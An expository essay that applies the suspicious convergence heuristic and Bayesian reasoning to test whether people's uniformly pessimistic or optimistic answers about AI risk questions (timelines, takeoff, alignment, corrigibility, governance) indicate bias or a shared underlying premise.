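# The suspicious convergence heuristic applied to beliefs about AI risk

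## What suspicious convergence is

Suspicious convergence occurs when a person's answers to separate questions all point in the direction they already favour, more often than one would expect from an honest search. The suspicious convergence heuristic is the rule of thumb that this pattern is a sign of bias. It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. It applies to beliefs about AI risk because an opinion on whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe depends on the answers to many separate questions.

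Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in that movement, explained the idea in 2016 with an invented dialogue. Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver answers that he thinks donating to the opera is also the best way to promote that.

Eleanor now has two possible explanations. The opera may really top both lists, or Oliver may love opera and have looked for reasons to keep his answer when she changed the question. Lewis argues that the first is much rarer than it sounds, so the second deserves serious weight. He also grants that Oliver could be both biased and right. A speaker's bias doesn't refute an argument, but it is a reason to discount the impression the speaker gives of which way the evidence points.

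### Why the best on one standard is seldom the best on another

Lewis pictures every option as a point on a chart with one standard along each axis. If the standards are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud, which he calls no convergence. If the standards always agree, the points fall on a straight line, which he calls strong convergence. Most real pairs of standards fall in between and show weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, because general fitness helps with both, but the link is loose. Lewis thinks charitable causes also show weak convergence, since what is good for the global poor is broadly good for the far future.

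Suppose there are 100 charities and no convergence. The best charity for the arts is then as likely as any other to be the best for welfare, so the chance that it is best for both is 1 in 100. For *n* charities, the chance is 1/*n*.

Weak convergence improves those odds, but only modestly. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes on statistics, has calculated the chance of a double winner for two standards whose scores follow the bell curve and have a correlation *r* (0 means unrelated, 1 means perfect agreement). With only two options, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is two in three when *r* is 0.5. The chance falls quickly as options are added. In simulations with a correlation of 0.25, there is a double winner about 18% of the time among ten options, against 10% for unrelated standards, and about 11% among twenty, against 5%. For even odds of a double winner among 100 options,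 the correlation must reach about 0.91. That is close to the correlation between one person's scores on two sittings of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which Gwern puts at around 0.95. Rankings of charities by their benefit to the arts and to human welfare seem unlikely to match nearly that closely.

There are two reasons why the top performer on one measure is often not the top performer on another. One is that, at the extreme, improving on one measure can mean doing worse on the other. In the general population, good runners also tend to be good throwers, but an elite sprinter and an elite discus thrower have each trained for one event at the expense of the other. Charities can specialise in the same way.

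The other reason is chance, which operates even where no trade-off exists. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, imagines a world in which wealth depends only, and equally, on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and around 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. The best combined score is therefore roughly 5.5 in the small group and roughly 6 in the large one. The richest person in this world is very clever but probably not the cleverest, because the slightly less clever are more numerous and so more likely to include someone exceptionally conscientious. Lewis gives a real example from tennis, where none of the players with the fastest serves on record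 was the best player of the time.

It isn't surprising for one option to be best by two standards when there are few options or the standards are closely related. If the only alternative to funding the opera were punching people in the face, the opera would be better by most standards. The best runner over 100 metres may also be the best over 200, since the two races test nearly the same thing. Lewis adds a third condition, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. When a few options are enormously better than the rest, a plot of the options stretches towards a tip, and one option is more likely to be best by both standards. He still thinks the typical choice between good causes involves many options, weak convergence between the standards and no option that is best by both.

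It is much easier to believe that something is good by two standards than that it is best by both. If the two standards for the 100 charities are unrelated, the best charity for the arts has a one in 100 chance of also being best for welfare, but a one in four chance of being in the top quarter, and any positive correlation raises that chance. Lewis distrusts the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. He finds it much more plausible that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally better than diets with meat for the environment and health, and still the right choice overall despite being somewhat worse on taste. Gwern similarly points out that the best all-round candidate will rarely come first on any single trait, so it is strange to expect or claim that a good option is best on all of them.

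Oliver can fairly reply that if the ranking for the arts were the only information available, the opera would be the best guess for welfare too, though very likely a wrong one. But people can usually study welfare directly, and coming top in a search for what helps people is much better evidence that a charity is best for welfare than coming top in a search for something else.

### Poor propagation and motivated stopping

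Eleanor can't tell from the odds alone whether Oliver is biased. Knowing how he reached his conclusion can help, and Lewis describes two habits to watch for, especially in oneself.

The first is poor propagation, in which someone changes their mind on one matter but leaves closely related conclusions unchanged. Someone newly convinced that the far future matters more than anything else would normally rethink which charities to support and what job to do. Propagation is poor if they keep the same charities and job, and use the new belief only to justify them.

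The second is motivated stopping, which means ending an inquiry at the point where it favours the answer one wanted. Lewis found it among people who accepted the overwhelming importance of the far future but still concluded that global poverty charities were the best way to serve it. They would name some benefit that fighting poverty has for later generations and remark that direct work on the far future is very speculative, and they tended to stop there. Few asked whether the supposed benefits for later generations were any less speculative, or why fighting poverty should be the best indirect route. Almost all the people who reached this conclusion were already committed to fighting global poverty, just as those who reached the matching conclusion about animal welfare were already committed to animals. Lewis admitted that he had made the same arguments himself.

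An insider might answer that commitment brings knowledge that outsiders lack. Lewis proposed some tests for distinguishing the influence of commitment from that of knowledge, such as whether the order in which people encounter the arguments affects their conclusions.

### One option on many standards, or many questions on one side

Lewis's form of the heuristic applies to a single option that is either judged best by several standards at once or still judged best after each new consideration. For example, an AI developer might hold that building ever larger models is the best way to make AI more capable and also the best way to make it safe. A campaigner who wanted to stop new data centres because of their water use might hear about extinction risk from AI and decide that stopping data centres is the best answer to that as well.

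The heuristic takes a different form when applied to whole worldviews. A person answers many separate questions, rather than ranking options, and every answer helps the same side.

A person's view of AI risk depends on their answers to several questions. One is how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and estimates of that date are called timelines. Another is whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, will be fast or slow. Others are how hard alignment is (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), whether a powerful system would be corrigible (let people correct it or shut it down), and whether governments would react in time. Any of these can be a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's overall view of AI risk. People often state that view as a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human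 extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A pessimist thinks such a catastrophe is likely, and an optimist thinks it is unlikely.

Suppose one person answers the five questions with "soon, fast, very hard, no, and no", and each answer raises their p(doom). Another answers "in many decades, slowly, fairly easy, yes, and yes", and each answer lowers it. Either person may have studied the questions separately and happened to reach answers that all point the same way, or may have started with an overall feeling about AI and based the answers on it. When that feeling is gloom, Jeffrey Heninger calls it a general factor of doom. Poor propagation can also occur here. Someone who used to expect human-level AI in 2070 and now expects it in 2030, but whose p(doom) and policy views haven't changed, should be able to explain why the date doesn't matter.

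Oliver's claim, an example of the first form, is surprising by itself because the opera had so many rivals. In the second form, the surprise has to build up over a number of questions. A question about takeoff may have only two broad answers, so it isn't odd if the answers to one or even two such questions suit a person. The surprise also builds up only to the extent that the questions are independent (philosophers also call them orthogonal), meaning that the answer to one gives no evidence about the answer to another. If the answers have a common cause, a single fact or premise that rightly bears on several of the questions, then answers that line up may be what a careful person should arrive at.

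### Agreement that confirms

In science, convergence is often excellent evidence. The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (a chemist's standard quantity of a substance). In a 1913 book, Perrin reviewed thirteen ways of finding the number, which started from widely different phenomena and gave values that agreed. He concluded that this agreement gave the real existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

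Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, gives the usual conditions for an argument from convergence: the starting points must be genuinely different, and the routes from them must be independent of one another. An error in one method then has no tendency to recur in another, so each added method lowers the chance that all of them are wrong. Philosophers still disagree about why the agreement among Perrin's results counts as evidence. Wesley Salmon thought the agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of molecules and atoms. Nancy Cartwright thinks it supports only a narrower inference, to the most probable cause. Richard Dawid adds that the argument also requires the absence of a good rival explanation. Some have doubted that the methods were fully independent, but Castellani finds broad agreement that the concordance adds something beyond the individual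 favourable results.

Perrin's case differs from Oliver's because Perrin's thirteen methods all addressed one question. A mole contains a fixed number of molecules, so methods that work must agree on it, while faulty methods could have given almost any number. In Oliver's case, the best option for the arts need not be the best for human welfare. Likewise, the answers about timelines and corrigibility need not favour the same side.

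It also matters whether anybody wanted the result. Castellani describes an example from early string theory. In 1971 the physicist Claud Lovelace found that a calculation in the theory made sense only if spacetime had 26 dimensions. He presented this at a seminar as a joke, and everyone laughed. Then a second line of reasoning gave 26, and by 1973 a third did too, and physicists in the field gradually accepted the number. No experimental evidence supported it, and the three lines of reasoning may not have been fully independent. Still, wishful thinking is a poor explanation for Lovelace's answer, which he himself found ridiculous, and a much better explanation for Oliver's.

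A pessimist or an optimist can therefore claim the kind of support Perrin had, if they meet the same conditions. Several different methods of estimating p(doom) would provide substantial support if they gave similar figures and were used by people who had no stake in the result and didn't copy from one another. One person's answers to five questions provide weaker support because they share at least one source, that person.

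### One-sided facts and one-sided policies

One-sided evidence is not always suspicious. *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (Yudkowsky 2007) distinguishes questions of simple fact from questions of policy. (Yudkowsky is now among the best-known pessimists about AI, but the essay is not about AI.) Life on Earth either arose by natural selection or it didn't. If it did, we should expect the evidence to be lopsided, because strong evidence is by definition the kind that turns up on only one side. Each fossil that fits the theory makes the theory more probable, so the next discovery is more likely to fit too.

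A policy has many consequences, and finding that one is good gives little reason to expect the next to be good. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for shops that could sell banned products. Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments for it, but he also said that some poor, badly educated mother of five would buy a drink made of sulfuric acid there for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a plain prediction, which supporters of the shops should be able to accept, and was puzzled when people heard it as a case for regulation. He thinks people who have taken a side feel obliged to deny every drawback of their own policy and every benefit of the other. He also warns against splitting the difference evenly, because one policy can be far better than another, though it will seldom be better in every respect.

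Disputes about AI include questions of fact, such as whether a given training method produces a corrigible system, and questions of policy, such as whether governments should halt AI development. On a question of fact, all the evidence may favor one answer. But someone who believes that a halt would prevent catastrophe without slowing medical progress, reducing income or weakening national security believes in a policy with no downsides. So does someone who believes that developing AI at full speed is both safest and best for prosperity.

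P(doom) is harder to classify. It is a probability about what will happen, so a one-sided case for a high or low figure isn't suspicious in itself. But the figure depends on many facts, and even if the evidence on each were overwhelming, some could raise it and others lower it. For example, we could be certain that human-level AI is near, which would raise the figure, and also certain that such systems are easy to correct, which would lower it.

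## How surprising it is when every answer points the same way

Testing a set of beliefs about AI for suspicious convergence requires a list of questions, a rule for scoring the answers, and an estimate of how often an honest person would give the same pattern of answers. Heninger (2022) provides a list in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, a post published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The list has nine questions that bear on whether AI ends in catastrophe, and Heninger suspected that people's answers to them agree more than they should.

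### Nine questions and their gloomy answers

Heninger didn't say which answer to each question is the gloomy one, but the natural choices are easy to fill in. AGI here means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

| | Question | Gloomy answer | Why it is gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long until someone develops AGI? | Not long | People have less time to prepare |
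| 2 | How sudden will takeoff be? | Very sudden | People have less time to react |
| 3 | How fragile are good values? | Very fragile | An AI with nearly the right values could still do terrible things |
| 4 | How hard is it to teach an AI a value system? | Hard | Developers may fail to give it the values they meant to |
| 5 | How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible? | Hard | People couldn't correct a system that turned out badly |
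| 6 | Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones? | No | Nobody gets a harmless warning |
| 7 | How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment? | Very likely | Humanity wouldn't survive the failure |
| 8 | How hard is it to design good governance of research that makes AI more capable? | Hard | Governments wouldn't know what to do |
| 9 | How hard is it to implement and enforce that governance? | Hard | Governments couldn't do it even if they knew |

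The scoring of the first two questions needs justification. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in a comment on Heninger's post that short timelines and a fast takeoff both leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. But someone might think an early arrival is safer, perhaps because a dangerous system would have fewer computers to run on, and so consider "soon" a hopeful answer. It is therefore best to ask people which answer would raise their p(doom) before asking which they believe.

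### Fixing the list before looking at the answers

A critic can easily create the appearance of suspicious convergence by choosing the questions after seeing the answers. Suppose a critic finds a pessimist's opinions on 20 independent questions and reports nine gloomy ones. If each opinion was as likely to be hopeful as gloomy, there was a 75% chance that the critic would find at least nine gloomy ones to report. Choosing the person after seeing the answers has a similar effect. If 512 people answered Heninger's questions by tossing coins, we should expect one of them to give nine gloomy answers, and that person may be the one who gets discussed.

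The wording of each question should also be settled in advance. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, run by the AI alignment group CaML, asked readers of an online forum how far they agreed with short statements about alignment. One reader objected that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions. He could imagine one definition of AGI under which it had already arrived and another under which it never would. A second reader had changed an answer considerably after learning what the pollsters meant. When a question is that vague, a pessimist can choose the pessimistic reading without noticing, and so can whoever scores the answer. The first reader suggested making each question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site.

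Heninger's first question, for example, needs a definition of AGI and a cut-off date. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which 59 people answered in February 2026 before a conference on existential risk, defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, 22% of them named 2030 or earlier and 73% named 2035 or earlier. So whether "soon" is a rare answer or a common one in this group depends on five years' difference in the cut-off. The median answer was 2033, and a cut-off there would divide the group roughly in half. (A group with different views would need a different date.)

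Two questions on a list can also measure the same opinion. Questions 8 and 9 may do this, since a person who thinks nobody could enforce good rules may not care whether anyone could design them. If no sensible person could give a pessimistic answer to one and an optimistic answer to the other, the two should count as one.

The overall conclusion doesn't belong on the list either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, including that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. That statement is close to a summary of a person's whole view, so their rating of it should agree with the answers that produced the view. We can learn very little about bias from their agreement.

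To look for such overlaps, Heninger suggested choosing "gloomy" or "hopeful" at random for each of the nine questions, then trying to write a plausible story of AI development in which all nine answers are true. If every attempt fails for many of the 512 possible combinations, the questions aren't independent.

One of the commenters on Heninger's post, who uses the name leogao, answered all nine questions. He leaned towards short timelines and mostly assumed a fast takeoff. He expected values to be fragile, corrigibility to be hard and enforcement to be hard, and he put extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. That makes six gloomy answers. On the hopeful side, he didn't expect teaching values to an AI to be hard, and he thought designing good governance was relatively easy if one ignores whether anybody could enforce it. (So he, at least, could tell questions 8 and 9 apart, though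 he doubted that the distinction was useful.)

The remaining answer is hard to score. Leogao thought that simple failures would come before catastrophic ones, which is the hopeful answer to question 6, but he didn't expect the simple failures to change people's minds enough. He has six gloomy answers if this one is scored literally, or seven if that doubt makes it gloomy. A scorer who already suspects him of bias will be tempted to count seven.

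### If the questions were independent

Suppose that the nine questions are independent and that an honest person is equally likely to give a gloomy or a hopeful answer to each. The probability that all nine answers are gloomy is then (1/2)⁹, which is 1/512 or about 0.2%.

Less complete agreement is much more common. There are 36 ways to give exactly seven gloomy answers, 9 ways to give eight and one way to give nine, so the probability of seven or more is 46/512, about 9%. The probability of six or more is 130/512, about 25%. Depending on how his sixth answer is counted, leogao gave six or seven gloomy answers, and neither total would be very surprising from an honest person.

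A probability of 1/512 isn't enough to justify an accusation, because every particular sequence of nine answers has that probability, including thoroughly mixed ones. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, illustrate this with birthdays. We would be astonished to meet four people who were all born on October 4, but not four people born on May 14, July 8, August 21 and December 25, although chance produces those exact dates just as rarely. They argue that the matching dates seem a bigger coincidence because some process other than chance would make them much more probable.

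Nine gloomy answers deserve attention because bias would produce them far more often than coin tossing would, whereas it wouldn't produce any particular mixed sequence more often. We need a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

Assuming even odds on each question is also a simplification. In Field's survey, only 27% of the experts agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An answer that most informed people give is weak evidence of bias in any one of them. If 77% of honest people gave a gloomy answer to three of the nine questions and half did so on the other six, the probability of nine gloomy answers would be about 1 in 140 instead of 1 in 512.

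### If the answers had a common cause

The assumption of independence does far more to the result than the assumption of even odds. A well-known criminal case shows how badly it can mislead. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infants after a medical witness testified about sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death. He had taken an estimate of how often it strikes a family like hers and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, and unknown genetic or environmental factors may make a second death much more likely in a family that has already had one. (An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003.)

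The letter also objected that the witness's source had used the same data to choose which family characteristics were relevant and to estimate how common such deaths were in families with those characteristics. Someone who chooses the questions after seeing the answers makes the same sort of mistake.

A common cause can link beliefs about AI, just as a shared gene might link those deaths. Suppose an honest person's nine answers depend on some premise about AI, which the person is equally likely to accept or reject. Each answer is gloomy with probability 0.8 if they accept the premise and 0.2 if they reject it. Once we know whether they accept it, knowing one answer doesn't help us predict another.

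Any single answer still has even odds of being gloomy. But for someone who accepts the premise, the probability of nine gloomy answers is 0.8⁹, about 0.134. For someone who rejects it, the probability is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. The average of the two is about 0.067, some 34 times as much as 1/512, even though the calculation assumes no bias.

We can model bias in almost the same way. Suppose a biased person is equally likely to lean gloomy or hopeful, and gives the answer that suits the lean 95% of the time. If the lean is gloomy, the probability of nine gloomy answers is 0.95⁹, or about 0.630. If the lean is hopeful, the probability is almost zero. Averaging the two cases gives an overall probability of about 0.315 for nine gloomy answers.

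| Who is answering | Probability of nine gloomy answers | Probability of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| Honest person, independent questions | 0.002 | 9% |
| Honest person, common cause | 0.067 | 37% |
| Biased person | 0.315 | 50% |

The model is symmetrical, so all these figures apply equally to an optimist with nine hopeful answers.

### From surprise to a probability of bias

The 0.315 is the chance that a biased person would give nine gloomy answers, not the chance that someone who gives them is biased. Calculating the second also requires a prior, the probability of bias we would have assigned before seeing any answers. The Royal Statistical Society described a related error in reports of the Clark trial. Some newspapers took 1 in 73 million to be the chance that the deaths were accidental. They should have compared how likely two deaths were under each explanation, since two murders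 may be even rarer than two cot deaths.

Bayes' rule, in the form that Griffiths and Tenenbaum use, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after seeing the evidence. With a prior of 10%, the odds of bias start at 1 to 9. If honest people treat the nine questions independently, the likelihood ratio is 0.315 divided by 1/512, or about 161. The odds become 161 to 9, so the probability of bias is about 95%. If honest answers have the common cause, the likelihood ratio is 0.315 divided by 0.067, or about 4.7. The odds become 4.7 to 9, so the probability of bias is about 34%.

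Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people, 100 are biased, and about 32 of those give nine gloomy answers. If the questions are independent, fewer than two of the 900 honest people do the same, so nearly everyone with nine gloomy answers is biased. If the answers have a common cause, about 60 honest people also give nine gloomy answers, so most people who do are honest.

The two verdicts are based on the same answers and the same prior. They differ only in whether the questions share a cause, which is the main factor in the verdict.

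Usually we won't know for certain whether honest answers have a common cause, and even a modest chance that they do matters a lot. Suppose we think it 80% likely that honest answers are independent and 20% likely that they have the common cause. The probability that an honest person gives nine gloomy answers is then about 0.015, nearly eight times 1/512, and the probability of bias drops from 95% to about 70%. If we think the two possibilities are equally likely, it drops to about 50%. To defend the 95% figure, a critic has to be very sure that honest answers are independent.

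### How the verdict moves with the inputs

All the inputs to this calculation are illustrative. The table below changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. Every row assumes that all the answers are gloomy.

| Change | Probability of bias, if independent | Probability of bias, if common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% prior, nine questions, 0.8, 95%) | 95% | 34% |
| Prior of 1% | 62% | 5% |
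| Prior of 5% | 89% | 20% |
| Prior of 20% | 98% | 54% |
| Prior of 50% | 99% | 82% |
| Three questions | 28% | 15% |
| Five questions | 58% | 21% |
| Fifteen questions | 99.9% | 59% |
| 0.6 in place of 0.8 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.7 in place of 0.8 | 95% | 63% |
| 0.9 in place of 0.8 | 95% | 15% |
| Biased person follows the lean 90% of the time | 92% | 24% |

(Where the 0.8 changes, the 0.2 changes with it, so that the two always add up to one.)

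The prior matters most when the answers have a common cause. Someone who thinks half of all commentators on AI are biased will still put the probability that a particular commentator is biased at 82%, and someone who thinks one in a hundred is biased will put it at 5%. Two critics with those priors could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about that commentator.

Three gloomy answers show little under either assumption. More questions help, as long as they differ enough from the ones already asked. Richard Korzekwa, another commenter on Heninger's post, listed some gloomy views that he thought would be hard to explain with a single premise about AI. They included the belief that early warnings won't change anybody's behaviour and confidence that the cost of computing power will keep falling. Kokotajlo agreed that those views should be only mildly correlated with views on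 timelines and takeoff, and wanted someone to test how closely they are correlated in practice. Questions about views like these would add more to a test than more questions about how hard alignment is.

The 0.8 measures how strongly the common cause influences each answer. At 0.5 the common cause has no effect, so the questions are independent and the probability of bias is 95%. As the number rises, an honest person's answers agree with each other more often, and uniform answers become weaker evidence of bias. At 0.95, an honest person with a premise and a biased person with a lean are equally likely to give nine gloomy answers, so the answers are not evidence either way and the probability of bias stays at 10%.

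The two models have the same form and differ only in that one number. A weak bias that a person follows 80% of the time would produce the same patterns of answers as the honest common cause, so we could not distinguish them by counting answers.

Even one exception makes bias much less likely. If one of the nine answers is hopeful, the probability of bias falls from 95% to 49% with independent questions, and from 34% to its starting value of 10% with the common cause. Leogao's six gloomy answers would put it below 1% on either assumption, because a person who follows a lean 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of giving three or more contrary answers out of nine. This is evidence only against a bias that consistent, so leogao could still have a weaker one. A person who wanted to look fair could also give a hopeful answer or two on questions they didn't care about.

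Surveys could in principle replace some of the guesses. Latent class analysis, a standard statistical method, sorts people into hidden groups and estimates how often each group gives each answer. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies it to a national survey of American adults on the risks and benefits of AI. Applied to Heninger's questions, the method would replace the 0.8 and 0.2 with estimates, although it wouldn't show whether a shared premise or a shared mood explained each group's answers.

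Existing surveys show some correlation between answers. Field found that experts who expected AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could always switch them off. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, people who expected AGI sooner tended to put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment higher, but the correlation was weak, with a magnitude of 0.25. For comparison, any two answers have a correlation of 0.36 in the common-cause model and 0.81 among biased people.

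The comparison is rough because the survey's figure relates one question to an overall risk estimate, and those ought to be correlated anyway. Most people at a conference on existential risk have also already decided that the risk is serious, which probably narrows the range of their answers. But suppose a survey did find a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of Heninger's questions. Everyone might be honest, with a common cause slightly weaker than the one above (0.75 instead of 0.8). Or about three people in ten might be strongly biased while the rest treated the questions as independent. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, so choosing between them would require some other reason to believe that the questions share a cause.

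## Checking whether the answers share a common cause

A single false belief can produce a whole series of errors. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* gives the example of an engineer planning a moon landing who thinks that objects there fall with an acceleration of 2.62 metres per second squared, when the true figure is 1.62. All her trajectories will be wrong for the same reason. A single true belief can just as easily produce a series of correct answers. An engineer with the right figure will get many trajectories right, and nobody would take that as a sign of bias.

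The most serious objection to the suspicious convergence heuristic is that a person's answers may all point the same way because the person found one important truth about AI and worked out what follows from it. This could be the case for a pessimist or for an optimist, whose premise might be that superintelligence is impossible.

Leogao raised the objection in his reply to Heninger, saying that his own answers were correlated because they came from one underlying model, and that many of the nine questions are different ways of asking about that model. He added that many combinations of answers may be incoherent, and that people good at finding the truth should end up agreeing on most questions, with only a few cruxes left.

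To explain why someone's answers are all gloomy, we need a premise that makes a gloomy answer likely on each question. Skill at finding the truth isn't enough, because good truth-seekers should agree with one another, but the true answers could be gloomy about corrigibility and hopeful about governance. Similarly, students who have mastered a subject give nearly the same answers as one another on a multiple-choice test, even though the correct letter varies from question to question.

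### What makes two questions independent

A premise of that kind makes the questions dependent on each other, so we need a definition of independence. Joshi calls two issues orthogonal if your position on one "doesn't commit you to any particular position" on the other. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, objects that commitment is too strong a requirement for dependence. Someone who supports publicly funded healthcare usually has reason to support publicly funded schools, although they could support one and oppose the other without contradiction. Joshi's definition would wrongly count these issues as orthogonal. It would also treat how hard it is to teach an AI values and how hard it is to make one corrigible as orthogonal questions, even though the same weakness in training methods could cause both problems.

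Michael Huemer defines two beliefs as unrelated if neither would, if true, be evidence for or against the other. This works for beliefs about healthcare and schools. But facts about who believes what are also evidence. Suppose people who expect AGI soon nearly always expect alignment to be hard, and we don't know whether they are well informed or have all copied one persuasive writer. If AGI then arrives early, they look better informed, which is some reason to trust them about alignment too. By Huemer's definition, the two beliefs would be related merely because the same people hold them. The same would be true of every cluster of beliefs, so no cluster would count as suspicious.

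Hedden avoids this by leaving out evidence about who believes what, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. He defines two beliefs, A and B, as independent if, given only the first-order evidence (the evidence that bears directly on the questions), learning that B is true would not change the probability of A. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A).

This is the most usable of the three definitions because people can apply it by asking themselves a question. Suppose someone puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40%, then imagines learning, from the engineering alone, that corrigibility is hard. If they would still say 40%, the two beliefs are independent for them. If they would say 60%, the beliefs are related, and the size of the change indicates how closely.

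Hedden concedes that the definition needs a sharp line between the two kinds of evidence, and he cites a paper in which he and Kevin Dorst argue that no such line exists. A respected researcher's forecast of AGI, for example, is both a reason to expect AGI and a fact about what the researcher believes. We can still set aside polls and endorsements and keep experiments, costs and arguments. This sorting will be imperfect, but it removes the evidence most likely to make the test circular.

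### Holding the common cause fixed

We can test a proposed common cause in four steps:

1. State it as a claim about the world that could turn out to be false.
2. Work out which answers it predicts, and how.
3. Hold it fixed: suppose that it is true and answer every question again, then suppose that it is false and do the same.
4. See whether the answers that it doesn't predict still favour one side.

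Joshi's engineer might also expect the spacesuits to cost too much, the landing site to be too rocky and the crew to fall ill. Her figure for gravity implies that landing will take a lot of fuel, but it doesn't imply any of the other problems. When a colleague corrects the figure, her fuel estimate should fall and her other estimates should stay the same. If those other estimates are all too pessimistic, gravity doesn't explain them, and perhaps she doesn't want the mission to go ahead. If her fuel estimate doesn't fall, gravity wasn't her reason for that estimate either.

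We can hold a premise fixed by looking only at people who accept it. If the premise is all that connects two questions, then among them a person's answer to one shouldn't help us guess their answer to the other.

Most proposed causes fail at the second step. Joshi considers several principles that might unite the opinions of American liberals or conservatives. One is the Priority View, the moral principle that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Whether it favours a higher minimum wage depends on a claim about economics. Someone who accepts the principle but thinks that minimum wages cost unskilled people their jobs should oppose them. Applying the principle to immigration requires a different factual claim, and applying it to affirmative action requires another. If those claims are independent of each other, so are the answers.

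Beliefs about AI have the same structure. "AGI is near" implies that governments will fail to control it only if we also assume that governments are slow. If a pessimist needs a new pessimistic assumption for each pessimistic answer, the convergence is still suspicious, because now the assumptions all lean the same way.

Reducing many answers to a few premises still makes their agreement less suspicious. Joshi points out that if five principles lie behind nine political opinions, someone who thinks their own side is right must still explain why the other side is reliably wrong about all five. But the challenge weakens as the number of principles falls, and with a single principle the special problem disappears. His example is Bob, a libertarian who thinks the state should provide little beyond police, courts and a few public goods. Bob will therefore oppose state spending on healthcare, unemployment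 insurance and housing, and the agreement among those three opinions is not suspicious.

### Kokotajlo and Korzekwa on the gloomy answers

Kokotajlo replied to Heninger that timelines, takeoff and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and he was surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated. He linked the first two to p(doom) because short timelines and fast takeoff leave little time to react. But p(doom) is the overall conclusion, so his claim concerns only two of Heninger's nine questions, the ones about timelines and takeoff.

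Korzekwa proposed a premise that could explain far more of the answers, which is that AGI is an attractor state, meaning that current research will lead to it by default, with relatively little warning. He thought this view makes people pessimistic about timelines, takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, the consequences of failing at the first attempt, and coordination between the people involved.

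If he is right, the premise predicts gloomy answers to at least six of Heninger's nine questions. The other three concern the fragility of values, the design of governance and whether simple failures come first, though "little warning" arguably covers the last one too. Three independent questions with even odds would all get gloomy answers one time in eight. Nine gloomy answers are therefore weak evidence of bias in someone who already accepts the attractor view.

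The last four beliefs in the table below are the ones that Korzekwa thought the attractor view doesn't explain. He suggested that a broader premise, that everything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations as well as AI, could explain them at least in part. He didn't go through the beliefs one by one for the broader premise, so the last column of this table is more open to dispute than the middle one. (Narrow AI is AI that does only particular kinds of task.)

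| Gloomy belief | Does the attractor view predict it? | Does the broader premise predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will come soon | Yes | No |
| Takeoff will be fast | Yes | No |
| Alignment is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Failing at the first attempt would be disastrous | Yes | No |
| Coordination on AI risk is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Early warnings won't improve anyone's behaviour | No | Mostly |
| Someone will put vast resources into AGI despite serious efforts to stop them | No | Partly |
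| Narrow AI hardly matters | No | Partly |
| Computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the present rate | No | No |

Korzekwa's reason for separating the last four is an example of holding a premise fixed. A pessimist could say that narrow AI won't matter because AGI will arrive before anyone can do much with it, which follows from the attractor view. But Korzekwa's impression was that people go further and think nobody can steer the world much without a superintelligence. We can check by asking the pessimist to suppose that AGI is 50 years away. If they still think narrow AI would hardly matter, short timelines weren't the reason.

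Coordination would also be hard if people could build AGI suddenly and by accident, as the attractor view implies. But Korzekwa thought that many pessimists instead believe the relevant institutions can't coordinate at all, in which case they should expect coordination to fail even if AGI required a slow, deliberate and highly visible project.

With the broader premise added, most of the nine beliefs in the table rest on two premises. Holding two gloomy premises wouldn't be surprising, even if they were independent. Heninger acknowledged that someone might group his questions under "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard" and expect answers to correlate within each group but not between the groups.

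The broader premise that large institutions are hard to steer needs scrutiny, though, because it comes close to just restating the pessimism. One check is whether a person also accepts the implications that don't suit them. The companies that make chips and train AI are large institutions too, so if the premise is true, we should be less confident that they will keep cutting costs or manage to build AGI against serious opposition. A pessimist should have an answer to this, such as that profit steers companies better than elections steer governments.

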